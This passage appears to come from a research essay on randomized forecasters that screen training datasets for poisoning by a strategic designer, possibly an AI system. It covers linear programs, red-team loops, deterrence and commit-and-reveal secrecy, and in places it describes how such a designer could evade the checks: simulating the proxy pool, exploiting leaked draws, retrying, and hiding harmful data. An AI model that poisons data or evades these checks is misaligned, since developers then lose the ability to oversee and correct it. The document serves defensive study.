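The constant of 100 is larger than necessary. For a miss rate of 30%, a million datasets and $\delta = 1\%$, the formula gives about 46,000 runs, but a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) shows that about 230 are enough, or about 400 for a trillion datasets. The number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of datasets the designer can choose from, so the vote remains practical even when that number is very large.

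When more than half of the pool misses a dataset, however, a majority vote does worse than a single secret draw. In the pool where three of ten configurations catch the dataset, a secret draw misses it 70% of the time, while a majority vote over all ten always accepts it. The forecaster could reject on three alarms instead of six, but would then have more false alarms.

Ahmadi and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10 with networks that contain random filters. Under a common attack, a vote over 11 networks with fixed filters was correct on 63.0% of pictures, and a vote over 30 runs with fresh filters was correct on 62.5%. Fixing the randomness therefore did not reduce accuracy in this test. But both defences did better against AutoAttack than against this attack, even though AutoAttack is usually the strongest of the three attacks used. This suggests that the attacks were poorly adapted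 to voting, so the true accuracy of both defences may be lower.

Some defences that add noise to each input also work without secrecy, but they assume that the attacker can make only small changes. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to a picture before classifying it. If an attacker moves the picture by a distance $a$, the probability of any given verdict changes by at most

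$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{a}{2\sigma}\right) - 1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For $a = \sigma$ this is 38%, and for $a = 4\sigma$ it is 95%, which is almost no protection. A designer who writes a dataset from scratch has no original to stay close to, so it can make $a$ as large as it likes.

Votes over parts of the training data have a similar limitation. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) protects a classifier against an attacker who inserts poisoned examples. The method splits the training data into separate parts, trains one classifier on each part and takes a majority vote. An inserted example affects only one part, so it can change only one vote. If the winning class leads by enough votes, a small number of insertions can't change the result.

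This method needs no secrecy either. As *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) describes it, a fixed hash function assigns each example to a part, and the training method is deterministic. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method by using each example in more than one classifier. Bagging, which trains on random samples that may overlap, gives probabilistic guarantees, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023).

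These guarantees hold only for a limited number of poisoned examples. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the result for at least half of the test pictures against nine insertions into a training set of 50,000. On MNIST, a simpler collection of handwritten digits, they could do so against more than 500 insertions. A forecaster could use the same idea if most of a dataset came from trusted sources and the designer had added only a few examples. It could train a proxy on each part of the dataset and decide the verdict by a vote among the proxies. The designer's examples would then affect only a few of the votes.

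A designer who writes the whole dataset can influence every part of it, so the vote guarantees nothing. Keeping the parts secret doesn't help much either if the harmful effect is spread evenly through the data, because every random sample then gives roughly the same forecast. Wang, Xu and colleagues saw this when they varied the sample size in their activation forecast.

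## Computing the probabilities and deterring the designer

With two configurations, the forecaster can find the best mixture by hand, by setting two miss rates equal. With ten configurations and a hundred datasets, it needs a *linear program*, which means minimizing a weighted sum of unknowns under limits that are also weighted sums. The unknowns here are the probabilities $p(k)$ and one extra number $s$, which caps the miss rate:

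$$\min_{p,\,s}\; s \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k p(k)\,e(k,d) \le s \;\text{ for every } d, \qquad \sum_k p(k) = 1, \qquad p(k) \ge 0$$

Each dataset contributes one constraint, and $S^*$ is the lowest $s$ for which some mixture satisfies every constraint. In the example where proxy A misses datasets 1 and 2 with probabilities 90% and 10%, and proxy B misses them with probabilities 20% and 80%, the solution is again to use A with probability 3/7, which gives a soundness error of 50%. A laptop can solve the program for ten configurations and a hundred datasets in well under a second.

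Standard solvers also return the designer's best mixture $q$ from the minimax theorem, which gives a weight for each dataset. With ten configurations, at most ten datasets need a positive weight, so the forecaster can study those few to see which harms its pool handles worst.

If every entry in the table is within 5 percentage points of the truth, the computed mixture is at most 10 percentage points worse than the best one. With ten runs per entry, the errors are often larger, so a cautious forecaster can enter the upper end of each confidence interval instead of the measured value.

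### Limits on compute and false alarms

Suppose configuration $k$ takes $c(k)$ GPU-hours and rejects a share $f(k)$ of harmless datasets. An average compute budget $C$ and a false alarm limit $F$ each add one line to the program:

$$\sum_k p(k)\,c(k) \le C, \qquad \sum_k p(k)\,f(k) \le F$$

In this invented extension of the example, A takes 10 GPU-hours and rejects 8% of harmless datasets, while B takes 40 GPU-hours and rejects 3%.

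| Limits | Probability of A | Soundness error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 50% |
| At most 25 GPU-hours on average | 50% | 55% |
| At most 5% false alarms | 40% | 52% |
| Both | No mixture qualifies | – |

The compute budget requires the forecaster to use A at least half the time, but the false alarm limit allows A at most 40% of the time, so the forecaster has to relax one of them. The solver also reports the value of relaxing each limit, which helps with this choice. With only the compute limit in force, each additional GPU-hour lowers the soundness error by 2.3 points until the budget reaches 27 hours, after which more compute does not lower it further.

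The budget applies to the average over many datasets. If each forecast also has its own compute limit, the forecaster should remove the configurations that exceed it from the pool.

A row of the table can also stand for several runs. Suppose A and B take equal compute, their noise is independent, and the forecaster has enough compute for an average of 1.5 runs per dataset. The forecaster can add a row for running both and rejecting if either raises an alarm. This row misses the first dataset 18% of the time and the second 8% of the time. The best plan is to run both half the time, A alone 18% of the time, and B alone 32% of the time. The soundness error falls from 50% to 31.5%, though false alarms rise.

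Sometimes the compute needed for a forecast depends on the previous draw, for instance when the forecaster has to load a different model. Li, Shen and Zheng (2020), in *Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense*, study a similar problem, in which a defender moves a computer system between configurations and each move uses resources. The defender's probabilities for the next configuration depend on the current one. They assume that the attacker always learns the previous configuration, so a defender who favors moves that use few resources becomes easier to predict. A forecaster with enough memory can avoid this tradeoff by keeping all its proxies loaded.

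### When the designer has too many datasets to list

The program needs a constraint for every dataset in $\mathcal{D}$, and nobody can list them all. The forecaster can start with a short list and let a *red team*, people or software playing the designer, extend it:

1. Solve the linear program for the datasets on the list.
2. Give the red team the resulting mixture, but not the draw, and ask for the harmful dataset with the highest miss rate.
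3. If that miss rate is above the program's $s$, add the dataset to the list and solve again. Otherwise stop.

Here is how the loop would run with the two proxies and a third dataset that each of them misses 75% of the time.

| Round | Datasets on the list | Probability of A | Program's $s$ | Red team's best miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 20% | 80%, with dataset 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 3/7 | 50% | 75%, with dataset 3 |
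| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 3/7 | 75% | 75%, nothing better |

Optimization researchers call this *constraint generation*. In the *double oracle* version, the forecaster also adds to its own set of configurations. After each round, it looks for a new one that does well against the designer's current mixture $q$, and the loop stops when neither side can improve.

In *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings*, Li and Vorobeychik (2015) randomize the decisions of a system such as an intrusion detector. Their linear program is too large to solve directly, so they use constraint generation, repeatedly computing the adversary's best response and adding constraints as needed. They also use a compact approximation of the decision rule, so the result is near-optimal rather than exact. In *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, they combine constraint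 generation with an integer program to train classifiers against rational evaders.

In those problems, software can search for the adversary's best response because the effect of changing an input is easy to calculate. A red team that designs datasets has to train models to find out whether a dataset is harmful, so it will probably miss some of the most effective attacks.

How much this matters depends on which way the error goes. For a fixed pool, the program's $s$ is always a valid lower bound on $S^*$, provided the miss rates are right and the datasets really are harmful, because extra datasets can only help the designer. The upper bound depends entirely on the red team. If the red team always comes within $\delta$ of the highest possible miss rate, then once the loop stops,

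$$s \;\le\; S^* \;\le\; S(p) \;\le\; s + \delta$$

and the mixture is within $\delta$ of the best. If nobody knows $\delta$, the forecaster only knows that the soundness error is at least $s$. A red team that failed to find dataset 3 would have stopped the loop in round 2 at 50%, when the true figure was 75%. The forecaster should therefore report the result as "at least 50%", and say how hard the red team searched.

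### Randomizing over continuous settings

Some settings, such as a learning rate or a threshold, can take any value in a range. The simplest approach is to choose a grid of values and treat each as a separate configuration, but this becomes impractical with many settings.

*Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* handles hundreds of continuous settings by restricting the shape of the mixture. The learner draws the weights of a linear classifier from a Gaussian distribution and chooses only the mean and spread for each weight. The data generator likewise chooses a mean and spread for every altered sample. To look for a Nash equilibrium, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts each player's choices in the direction that lowers that player's expected cost.

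Rota Bulò and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, spam and malware in PDF files. The PDF collection had 5,993 malicious and 5,951 harmless files, each represented by 114 keywords. They trained on 1,000 files and let the attacker add keywords but not remove any, since removal might break the malware. For spam, they used 1,000 word features, trained on 1,000 of the oldest 5,000 emails and tested on about 2,000 later ones. They set each classifier to reject 1% of legitimate items and plotted the share of attacks it caught as the attacker made larger changes.

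Without an attack, all the classifiers did about equally well on digits and spam. Under attack, the randomized method and a deterministic method designed for worst-case changes to the features both clearly beat an ordinary support vector machine on spam and PDF files. The older prediction game without randomization did not. On PDF files, the two robust methods caught slightly fewer attacks when the attacker changed nothing.

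These results are weak evidence for hiding a draw. The attackers in the tests knew the classifier perfectly, so nothing was hidden from them. The learner also had little room to randomize, because the variance of each weight could not exceed 0.001. Rota Bulò and colleagues attribute the improvement on spam to more evenly spread weights, which force an attacker to change more words, and they leave the role of randomization itself open. Training against a randomizing opponent may have produced a better fixed classifier.

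### Random thresholds

Choosing at random among thresholds for one proxy can't produce fewer misses than always using the strictest threshold. It can still be useful if false alarms matter and larger effects do more harm. Suppose a proxy measures how many percentage points a dataset adds to some unwanted behavior, and the harm is proportional to that number. A threshold of 10 points rejects 12% of harmless datasets, and a threshold of 20 points rejects 2%. If either threshold is fixed, the designer submits a dataset just below it, which causes a harm of about 10 or 20.

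If the forecaster chooses between the thresholds by coin toss, the designer can cause a harm of 10 for certain or a harm of 20 half the time. The expected harm is 10 either way, the same as with the strict threshold, but the false alarm rate falls from 12% to 7%.

In *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, Lisý, Kessl and Pevný analyze random thresholds of this kind for spam filters and intrusion detectors. They note that a rational attacker can stay just below a fixed threshold. In their game, the attacker's payoff depends on whether the attack is detected, and the detector incurs a penalty for false alarms.

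### Targeted and untargeted attacks

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, ask how a defender should choose between two classifiers that aren't equally accurate. In their model of a targeted attack, the attacker picks one classifier to evade and always succeeds if the defender uses it. If the defender uses the other one, the attack succeeds with probability $1-\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the share of ordinary inputs on which the two classifiers disagree. The defender's best strategy is always to use each classifier with probability $1/2$, however much their accuracy differs, and attacks then succeed with probability $1 - \Delta/2$.

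Under this formula, if two classifiers are each wrong on 5% of inputs, they can disagree on at most 10%, so an attack targeting one of them evades a classifier chosen by coin toss at least 95% of the time. Less accurate classifiers could disagree more and so do better under attack. Vorobeychik and Li don't recommend inaccurate classifiers, and the result depends on the assumption that attacks carry over from one classifier to the other as often as the two agree on ordinary inputs. A forecaster who has measured $e(k,d)$ doesn't need that assumption. But the result suggests that proxies may become more alike as they improve, which would leave less to gain from choosing among them at random.

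When attacks are indiscriminate, the defender should usually use the more accurate classifier every time. In forecasting, the equivalent of an indiscriminate attack is a dataset that is harmful by accident. A forecaster who faces both strategic and accidental harm can minimize a weighted average of the soundness error and the miss rate on accidents, which is still a linear program. Suppose A misses 5% of accidentally harmful datasets and B misses 10%. The best mixture is still 3/7 if a strategic designer wrote more than one in fifteen of the harmful datasets. Below that share, the forecaster should always use A. As in Vorobeychik and Li's results, the switch between randomizing and not randomizing is sudden.

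### Making honest data the better choice

So far the designer always submits something harmful. If getting caught is bad enough, it might prefer to submit honest data. With a reward $G$ for passing, a penalty $L$ for getting caught and a miss rate of $m$, its expected payoff from harmful data is again $mG - (1-m)L$. If honest data brings neither gain nor loss, the designer prefers it when

$$m < \frac{L}{G+L}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \frac{L}{G} > \frac{m}{1-m}$$

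For the two proxies, the table gives the loss at which the designer becomes indifferent. Anything larger deters it.

| Forecaster's choice | Soundness error | Loss needed |
|---|---|---|
| Run both (independent noise) | 18% | 0.22 × G |
| Best mixture | 50% | 1 × G |
| Best mixture, with dataset 3 available | 75% | 3 × G |
| Always B | 80% | 4 × G |
| Always A | 90% | 9 × G |

Lowering the soundness error from 80% to 50% cuts the loss needed to deter the designer from $4G$ to $G$. Randomizing can therefore be a stronger deterrent than the miss rates suggest if the available penalty falls between those two values. But if the whole pool always misses a particular dataset, no penalty will deter the designer from submitting it.

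False alarms weaken deterrence, because an honest designer sometimes suffers the penalty too. If honest data earns $H$ when accepted, and the forecaster wrongly rejects it with probability $f$, honesty is the better choice when

$$(1-f)H - fL \;>\; mG - (1-m)L$$

With $m = 50\%$, $f = 5\%$ and no reward, $L$ has to exceed $1.11G$ instead of $G$. A reward of $0.3G$ for accepted honest data lowers this to $0.48G$. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, study leaders who commit to such payments along with their mixed strategy. They find efficient algorithms for some versions of the problem and prove others computationally hard. But a forecaster can't distinguish honest data from harmful data that it missed, so a designer who passes with a harmful dataset would probably collect the reward too. A reward paid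 for every acceptance raises $G$ along with $H$, so the reward helps only if the forecaster can withhold it until somebody has tested the trained model.

### What would an AI designer lose?

A human designer could lose a job or face prosecution, but it is much less clear what would count as a loss for an AI system.

In the mildest case, the forecaster only rejects the dataset, and the designer loses just its effort. $L$ is then close to zero, so harmful data is worth trying at almost any miss rate. An automated researcher that submits 150 proposals and is scored only on the accepted ones is roughly in this position.

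Besides rejecting the dataset, developers could end the system's access to training data, retrain it or replace it. These count as losses only if the system has goals that extend beyond the current task and that the intervention would frustrate. A system that expects its developers to replace it soon anyway may have little to lose. But an AI system often runs as many copies with the same weights, so catching one copy would give developers reason to distrust them all. If the copies care about a shared goal, that could make $L$ far larger than it would be for a single human.

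A penalty applied during training, by lowering the system's reward whenever the forecaster rejects its data, changes how the system behaves later. The system might learn either to write honest data or to avoid detection. The deterrence formula can't be used to predict which, because it assumes the designer's preferences are fixed. It is also of little use for a designer with no ill intent that drifts towards whatever the forecaster accepts, because that designer isn't weighing a gain against a loss.

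A rejection is also poor evidence of malice. Suppose one submission in a hundred is deliberately harmful, and the forecaster rejects half of those and 5% of the rest. Then only about 9% of the rejected datasets are deliberately harmful. A heavy penalty for every rejection would fall mostly on honest designers, so developers would have to investigate before imposing one, and the effective $L$ depends on how often an investigation succeeds. I would not count on deterrence when setting the miss rate that a forecaster can accept from an AI designer.

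### When the two sides value datasets differently

The designer may also value the datasets differently from the forecaster. In this example, the miss rates stay the same but the stakes differ. When the forecaster catches a dataset, the designer loses 4 and the forecaster loses nothing.

| | Designer's gain if it passes | Forecaster's loss if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Dataset 2 | 4 | 10 |

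The forecaster would much rather face dataset 1, and it can choose the mixture so that the designer prefers dataset 1 too. Conitzer and Sandholm published the standard method for finding such a mixture in 2006. Their method solves one linear program for each action the follower could take, which here means each dataset $d$ the designer could choose. The program for $d$ finds the mixture that minimizes the forecaster's loss among those to which $d$ is a best response. The forecaster then uses the mixture with the lowest loss across all the programs.

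If the forecaster uses A with probability $p$, the designer's expected payoff is $14(0.2 + 0.7p) - 4$ from dataset 1 and $8(0.8 - 0.7p) - 4$ from dataset 2. The designer prefers dataset 1 when $p$ is above 0.234.

- In the program for dataset 1, $p$ must be at least 0.234. The forecaster's loss is $2(0.2 + 0.7p)$, which is lowest at $p = 0.234$, where it equals 0.73.
- In the program for dataset 2, $p$ can be at most 0.234. The loss is $10(0.8 - 0.7p)$, which is also lowest at $p = 0.234$, where it equals 6.36.

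The forecaster therefore uses A with probability 0.234 and relies on the designer to break the tie in favor of dataset 1. Including honest data as an option would add a third program, but that program has no solution here because deterring dataset 1 requires $p$ below 0.122 and deterring dataset 2 requires $p$ above 0.429.

With a hundred datasets, the method solves a hundred small linear programs, which is easy. Conitzer and Korzhyk show in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* how to merge them into one.

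### When the forecaster doesn't know the designer's type

The calculation becomes much harder if the forecaster is unsure what the designer wants. In a *Bayesian* Stackelberg game, the follower has one of several *types*, each with its own payoffs, and the leader knows only how likely each type is. The leader must choose one mixture for all of them. The 2006 method then requires a linear program for every combination of the types' responses. If each of five types can choose among a hundred datasets, that is $100^5$, or ten billion, linear programs. The problem is NP-hard, so probably no method is fast in every case.

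Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *Playing Games for Security*, introduced an algorithm called DOBSS that avoids listing the combinations. Each type responds to the mixture on its own, so DOBSS gives each type its own yes/no variables. The variable $q_\ell(d)$ is 1 if type $\ell$ submits dataset $d$ and 0 otherwise. If $u_\ell(k,d)$ is that type's expected payoff when the forecaster draws configuration $k$, the central constraint is

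$$0 \;\le\; a_\ell - \sum_k p(k)\,u_\ell(k,d) \;\le\; M\bigl(1 - q_\ell(d)\bigr)$$

where $M$ is a very large number. The left-hand side makes $a_\ell$ at least as large as the payoff from any dataset. For the dataset that the type submits, the right-hand side is zero, so $a_\ell$ must equal its payoff. That dataset is therefore a best response. For all other datasets, $M$ makes the right-hand limit irrelevant.

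The forecaster's expected loss still contains products of $p(k)$ and $q_\ell(d)$. DOBSS replaces each product with a new variable, which gives a single mixed-integer linear program. With five types and a hundred datasets, the program has 500 yes/no variables. In the worst case, a solver must check exponentially many combinations, but it can usually rule out most of them early.

Paruchuri and colleagues tested DOBSS on games in which a robot patrols two houses and a robber who knows the patrol probabilities chooses one to rob. With two houses in total and fourteen types of robber, the older method took about 1,000 seconds and DOBSS less than 0.1. With three houses, the older method could solve games with only up to seven types within half an hour, while DOBSS solved games with fourteen types in under 10 seconds. But with seven houses, almost all games with more than eight types took DOBSS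 longer than half an hour on a desktop computer of the time. Airport police later used schedules based on DOBSS.

A forecaster can avoid the hard problem if its loss equals the designer's gain for every type. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, study a defender like this whose losses also include false alarms. False alarms again leave the game essentially zero-sum, even though the defender doesn't know the attacker's type. With a fixed pool, each type then needs only linear constraints (500 in the example) and no yes/no variables. The problem is hard only when the types are unknown and the stakes aren't opposed. A forecaster who minimizes the soundness error avoids this difficulty, because that error doesn't depend on what the designer wants.

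### How much a wrong guess costs

The mixture with $p = 0.234$ has a loss of 0.73 if the forecaster has judged the designer's preferences correctly, but 6.36 if the designer submits dataset 2 instead. A cautious forecaster can ignore the designer's preferences and minimize its own worst-case loss. To do this, it solves the original linear program with each dataset's miss rate multiplied by the forecaster's loss. The solution uses A with probability 0.905 and has a loss of 1.67 whichever dataset the designer submits.

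There are also mixtures between these two. The forecaster believes dataset 2 is worth 4 to the designer, and the last column of the table shows how much it would have to be worth before the designer would switch.

| Probability of A | Loss from dataset 1 | Loss from dataset 2 | Designer switches to dataset 2 above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.234 | 0.73 | 6.36 | 4.0 |
| 0.300 | 0.82 | 5.90 | 5.7 |
| 0.500 | 1.10 | 4.50 | 13.1 |
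| 0.905 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 66 |

At $p = 0.234$, a tiny underestimate of what dataset 2 is worth to the designer raises the loss almost ninefold. Small errors in the zero-sum program never have such large effects. Moving to $p = 0.3$ adds only 0.09 to the loss and leaves room for a fair-sized error, so a forecaster who wants to steer the designer should always include such a margin.

Suppose the forecaster assigns probability $r$ to the designer wanting only dataset 2 and submitting it whatever the mixture. If $r$ is below one in six, $p = 0.234$ has the lowest expected loss. If $r$ is higher, the forecaster should always use A. For a known $r$, the cautious mixture is a best choice only at exactly one in six, where it ties with the other two, but it keeps the loss at 1.67 without any estimate of $r$.

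Steering is prudent when the forecaster has good evidence of what the designer wants, knows that the designer has learned the mixture, and could tolerate the worse harm if it were wrong. A company that deals repeatedly with the same data suppliers might be in that position. With an AI designer, the cautious mixture is the safer default because the designer's preferences are often in doubt. This mixture requires the forecaster to know only its own losses and the miss rates of its pool.

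## Keeping the draw secret through repeated submissions

These mixtures protect the forecaster only if the designer doesn't know the draw when it submits a dataset, so the forecaster has to keep the draw secret until then. The forecaster should also be able to prove afterwards that it drew honestly, because staff who like a dataset could otherwise pick the most lenient proxy and call the choice random.

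### The drawing procedure

The forecaster can do both with a *hash function*, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint. For each dataset, the forecaster could proceed as follows:

1. Publish the mixture and the fingerprint of a long random number $r$, but keep $r$ itself secret. This commits the forecaster to $r$ before it has seen the dataset.
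2. Freeze the dataset and publish its fingerprint. The designer can no longer change the data, and the developers can check that the target model trains on the same file.
3. Wait for the next number from a public randomness beacon (a service that publishes a new random number at regular intervals). Hash this number together with $r$ and read the result as a fraction between 0 and 1. In the two-proxy example, the forecaster uses A if the fraction is below 3/7 and B otherwise.
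4. Run the chosen configuration on computers that the designer can't observe, and announce only the verdict, at a fixed time.
5. Record the run and the verdict in a log that staff can add to but not edit.
6. Reveal $r$ once the verdict is final. Anyone can then check $r$ against its fingerprint and repeat the calculation in step 3.

Cryptographers call this *commit-and-reveal*. The procedure needs the beacon because an employee who knew $r$ could otherwise tell the designer the draw before the designer submitted. It needs $r$ because the draw would otherwise be public while the forecast was still running, and a designer with access to the cluster might interfere with the run.

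If the forecaster skipped both and derived the draw from the dataset's own fingerprint, the designer could make trivial edits until the fingerprint selected the configuration it wanted. This would take about eight tries with eight equally likely configurations. The designer could also work out the committed draw by trial and error if $r$ is short. With no $r$ at all, for example, the forecaster would publish only the fingerprint of the words "configuration 3", and the designer could hash all eight names and compare. Each dataset also needs its own $r$, since revealing a shared one would expose draws that are still in use.

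The fixed time in step 4 matters if configurations differ in speed. If A takes 10 hours and B takes 40, a verdict after 10 hours reveals that A was drawn. This doesn't harm a forecast whose dataset is already frozen, but it is a problem if the forecaster plans to use the same configuration again.

The log prevents quiet reruns because every dataset fingerprint the forecaster publishes must have exactly one verdict. The reveal proves that the draw was honest, but not that staff ran the configuration or reported its result truthfully. An auditor can check the staff's work by rerunning a sample of forecasts, although noise will change some verdicts.

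### Revealed and leaked draws

There is a short proof that randomizing can't beat the best fixed configuration when the designer sees the draw. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, give the argument for a defender who places sensors in a network and an attacker who picks a route. In forecasting terms, a designer who sees configuration $k$ submits the dataset that $k$ misses most often. Its overall chance of passing is then a weighted average of the configurations' worst miss rates, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member:

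$$\sum_k p(k)\,\max_d e(k,d) \;\ge\; \min_k \max_d e(k,d)$$

In the two-proxy example, A misses datasets 1 and 2 with probabilities 90% and 10%, and B misses them with probabilities 20% and 80%. The best mixture uses A with probability 3/7 and B with probability 4/7, which gives a soundness error of 50%. If the designer can see the draw before choosing a dataset, the designer passes with probability 3/7 × 90% + 4/7 × 80% = 84.3%. The forecaster would then do better by always using B, which limits that probability to 80%.

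If the draw leaks only sometimes, with probability $\lambda$, the designer passes with probability

$$(1-\lambda)\times 50\% + \lambda \times 84.3\%$$

This stays below 80% as long as $\lambda$ is below 87.5%. Up to that threshold, 3/7 remains the best probability, so the forecaster doesn't need to adjust the mixture. Above it, the forecaster should always use B. The threshold depends on the table of miss rates. It is 67% in the earlier example with three datasets, where the best mixture used A 40% of the time.

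An unreliable clue also helps the designer. Suppose the designer can guess the draw from network traffic and is right three times in four, whichever proxy the forecaster has drawn. The designer then passes 67% of the time, the same rate as if it learned the draw with certainty half the time.

Other leaks reveal only part of the configuration, such as a job log that shows the model family but not the test prompts. Xu, Jiang and colleagues study a similar problem in *Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015), with two guards and four targets, where the attacker can see whether target 1 has a guard. The defender gets 1 for stopping an attack on target 1 or 2 and −2 if the attack succeeds. For target 3 or 4, the defender gets 2 for stopping the attack and −1 if it succeeds.

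| Defender's plan | Payoff without a leak | Payoff with the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Guard 1 and 2 together (2/3) or 3 and 4 together (1/3) | 0 | −1.33 |
| Mix all six pairs, guarding each target as often as before | 0 | −0.89 |
| Always guard 1, plus 2 (5/9), 3 (2/9) or 4 (2/9) | −0.33 | −0.33 |

Under the plan in the top row, an attacker who sees a guard at target 1 knows that targets 3 and 4 are open. The plan in the bottom row does best against the leak because target 1 always has a guard, so the attacker learns nothing by looking at it. A forecaster whose logs show the model family could likewise use the same family every time and randomize only the prompts and the judge. This would probably raise the soundness error somewhat if the logs did not leak.

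Finding the best strategy against leaks is NP-hard even in this simple kind of game. In simulated games with 20 targets, Xu and colleagues found that a leak caused about half as much loss under the optimal strategy as under the standard method.

*Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization* (Xu, Dughmi and colleagues, 2017) proposes a remedy for a defender who doesn't know where the leak is. Many mixtures guard any given target equally often, and the defender picks the one with the highest entropy, meaning the least predictable. In simulated schedules for air marshals on 100 flights, the standard method used 53 different plans on average, while almost all of the 100,000 plans drawn by the maximum-entropy method were different. In other simulations, a strategy designed for one particular leak did better when the defender had identified the leak correctly,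 but worse when the defender was wrong about which target leaked or had been tricked by the attacker into believing in a leak that didn't exist.

A forecaster can make only limited use of this remedy. Its linear program also tends to give mixtures of few configurations, but the forecaster usually can't replace such a mixture with a more varied one that has the same miss rate on every dataset. It can add variety this way only in interchangeable parts of a configuration, such as equally good sets of test prompts.

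### A small pool is a short key

Choosing among eight equally likely configurations takes only three random bits, and a designer that can run all eight itself doesn't need to guess the draw. If it finds one dataset that passes all eight, keeping the draw secret doesn't help the forecaster. If its best dataset reliably passes six, it succeeds 75% of the time.

An AI designer could plausibly have enough compute for this search. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, a group of agents trained and scored about 150 small models in one run. With the same compute, the designer could test about 18 candidate datasets against eight proxies of similar size.

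Adding configurations to a pool improves security more slowly than adding bits to a cipher's key. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, and no single guess works for all of them. An extra configuration adds only one more test for the designer's dataset to pass, and a dataset that passes the first eight may well pass the ninth.

The number of possible draws can therefore be misleading. A forecaster that secretly picks 80 test prompts from a bank of 1,000 has more than $10^{119}$ possible draws. But if a harmful dataset has no visible effect on most prompts in the bank, it will pass under nearly all of these draws. The relevant measure is the share of draws that a single dataset can pass, which is the soundness error.

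### Should the forecaster also hide the method?

A designer that doesn't know the pool can't simulate it, so hiding the method could help more than hiding the draw. In the example with 100 harmful datasets, A missed 5 and B missed a different 10. A designer that knows nothing about the forecaster and submits one of the 100 at random gets past A only 5% of the time.

Security researchers have studied the benefits of this kind of secrecy. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy*, review 24 articles on how defenders can mislead attackers. They study deception because intruders learn about a network through reconnaissance, while its defenders know little about the intruders. Kouam and Rass (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, compare attackers who know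 exactly where a defender's detectors are, attackers who have only probabilistic beliefs about the locations, and attackers who know nothing about them. They report that a defender who can't hide its choices completely can still reduce its disadvantage by shaping the attacker's beliefs. Their defender doesn't randomize, because they consider random responses hard to carry out in real organizations. It therefore depends more on secrecy than a forecaster with a hidden draw would.

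But one leak can spoil a secret method for a long time. If the forecaster always uses A, a leak raises the designer's chance of passing from 5% to 100%. If the forecaster chooses between A and B by a secret coin toss, a leak raises it only from 7.5% to 50%. The coin toss is better once the chance that the method has leaked exceeds about 5%. That chance is probably higher than 5% when an AI system works inside the company and can read its code. So even a forecaster that hides its method should usually randomize.

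Publishing the method lets outside researchers look for shared blind spots and report them before a designer exploits them. It also lets honest designers test their data in advance and contest a false alarm. But a dishonest designer can use the same information to run the pool privately. Outside researchers are most useful if they search for blind spots and the forecaster can fix what they find, and neither is certain.

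The forecaster can also apply commit-and-reveal to the method. It publishes a fingerprint of its code and shows the code to a few auditors, then releases the code publicly when it retires the pool. This keeps the method from outside designers while the pool is in use and lets the public check it afterward, although under Kerckhoffs's principle the forecaster can't count on that secrecy.

### A designer who watches past draws

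Over many submissions, a designer can learn from earlier draws. Computer scientists have studied this problem for *online algorithms*, which must respond to each request before the next one arrives. A standard example is a cache that holds $K$ pages of memory and must discard one whenever a program needs a page that isn't there. The *competitive ratio* is roughly the number of pages the algorithm loads divided by the number it would load if given all the requests in advance.

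For a cache of 100 pages, no deterministic rule can have a ratio below 100, but a randomized rule can achieve about 5.2. This improvement holds against an *oblivious* adversary, who knows the rule but must choose all the requests beforehand. An *adaptive* adversary can watch which pages the rule discards and then request those.

*On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* (Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, 1994) shows that randomizing does not help against the strongest adaptive adversary, which sees all earlier answers and is scored on the best possible solution in hindsight. If a randomized algorithm achieves some competitive ratio against this adversary, a deterministic algorithm can achieve the same ratio.

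Their proof treats the problem as a game in which either the adversary or the algorithm has a winning strategy. If the adversary had one, it would beat every deterministic algorithm, and therefore every randomized algorithm, since a randomized algorithm is a random choice among deterministic ones. So if some randomized algorithm achieves the ratio, the adversary has no winning strategy, and the algorithm must have a deterministic one.

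The proof shows only that the deterministic algorithm exists. Ben-David and colleagues cite a game in which a computer can carry out a good randomized strategy but no comparable deterministic one. *Randomized Distributed Online Algorithms Against Adaptive Offline Adversaries* (Boyar, Ellen and Larsen, 2020) shows that the theorem can fail in distributed systems.

Fresh secret draws may still help a forecaster despite the theorem. A cache's contents depend on its earlier random choices, so an adversary who sees those choices knows something about its current state. If the forecaster makes an independent draw for every dataset, the designer learns nothing about the next draw from earlier ones. But if the forecaster draws one configuration in January and uses it all year, the designer can learn from the past much as the adaptive adversary does.

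### Retries

Even fresh draws don't protect a forecaster that allows unlimited attempts if rejection has no consequences and the noise is independent between runs. In the two-proxy example, each attempt passes half the time, so at least one of two attempts passes with probability $1 - 0.5^2 = 75\%$.

If the forecaster keeps one secret draw for both attempts, the designer can submit dataset 1 and then dataset 2, one of which suits whichever proxy the forecaster is using. Two attempts then succeed 91% of the time against A and 84% against B, or 87% on average.

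| Free attempts | Always B | One secret draw, kept | Fresh draw each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 96% | 87% | 75% |
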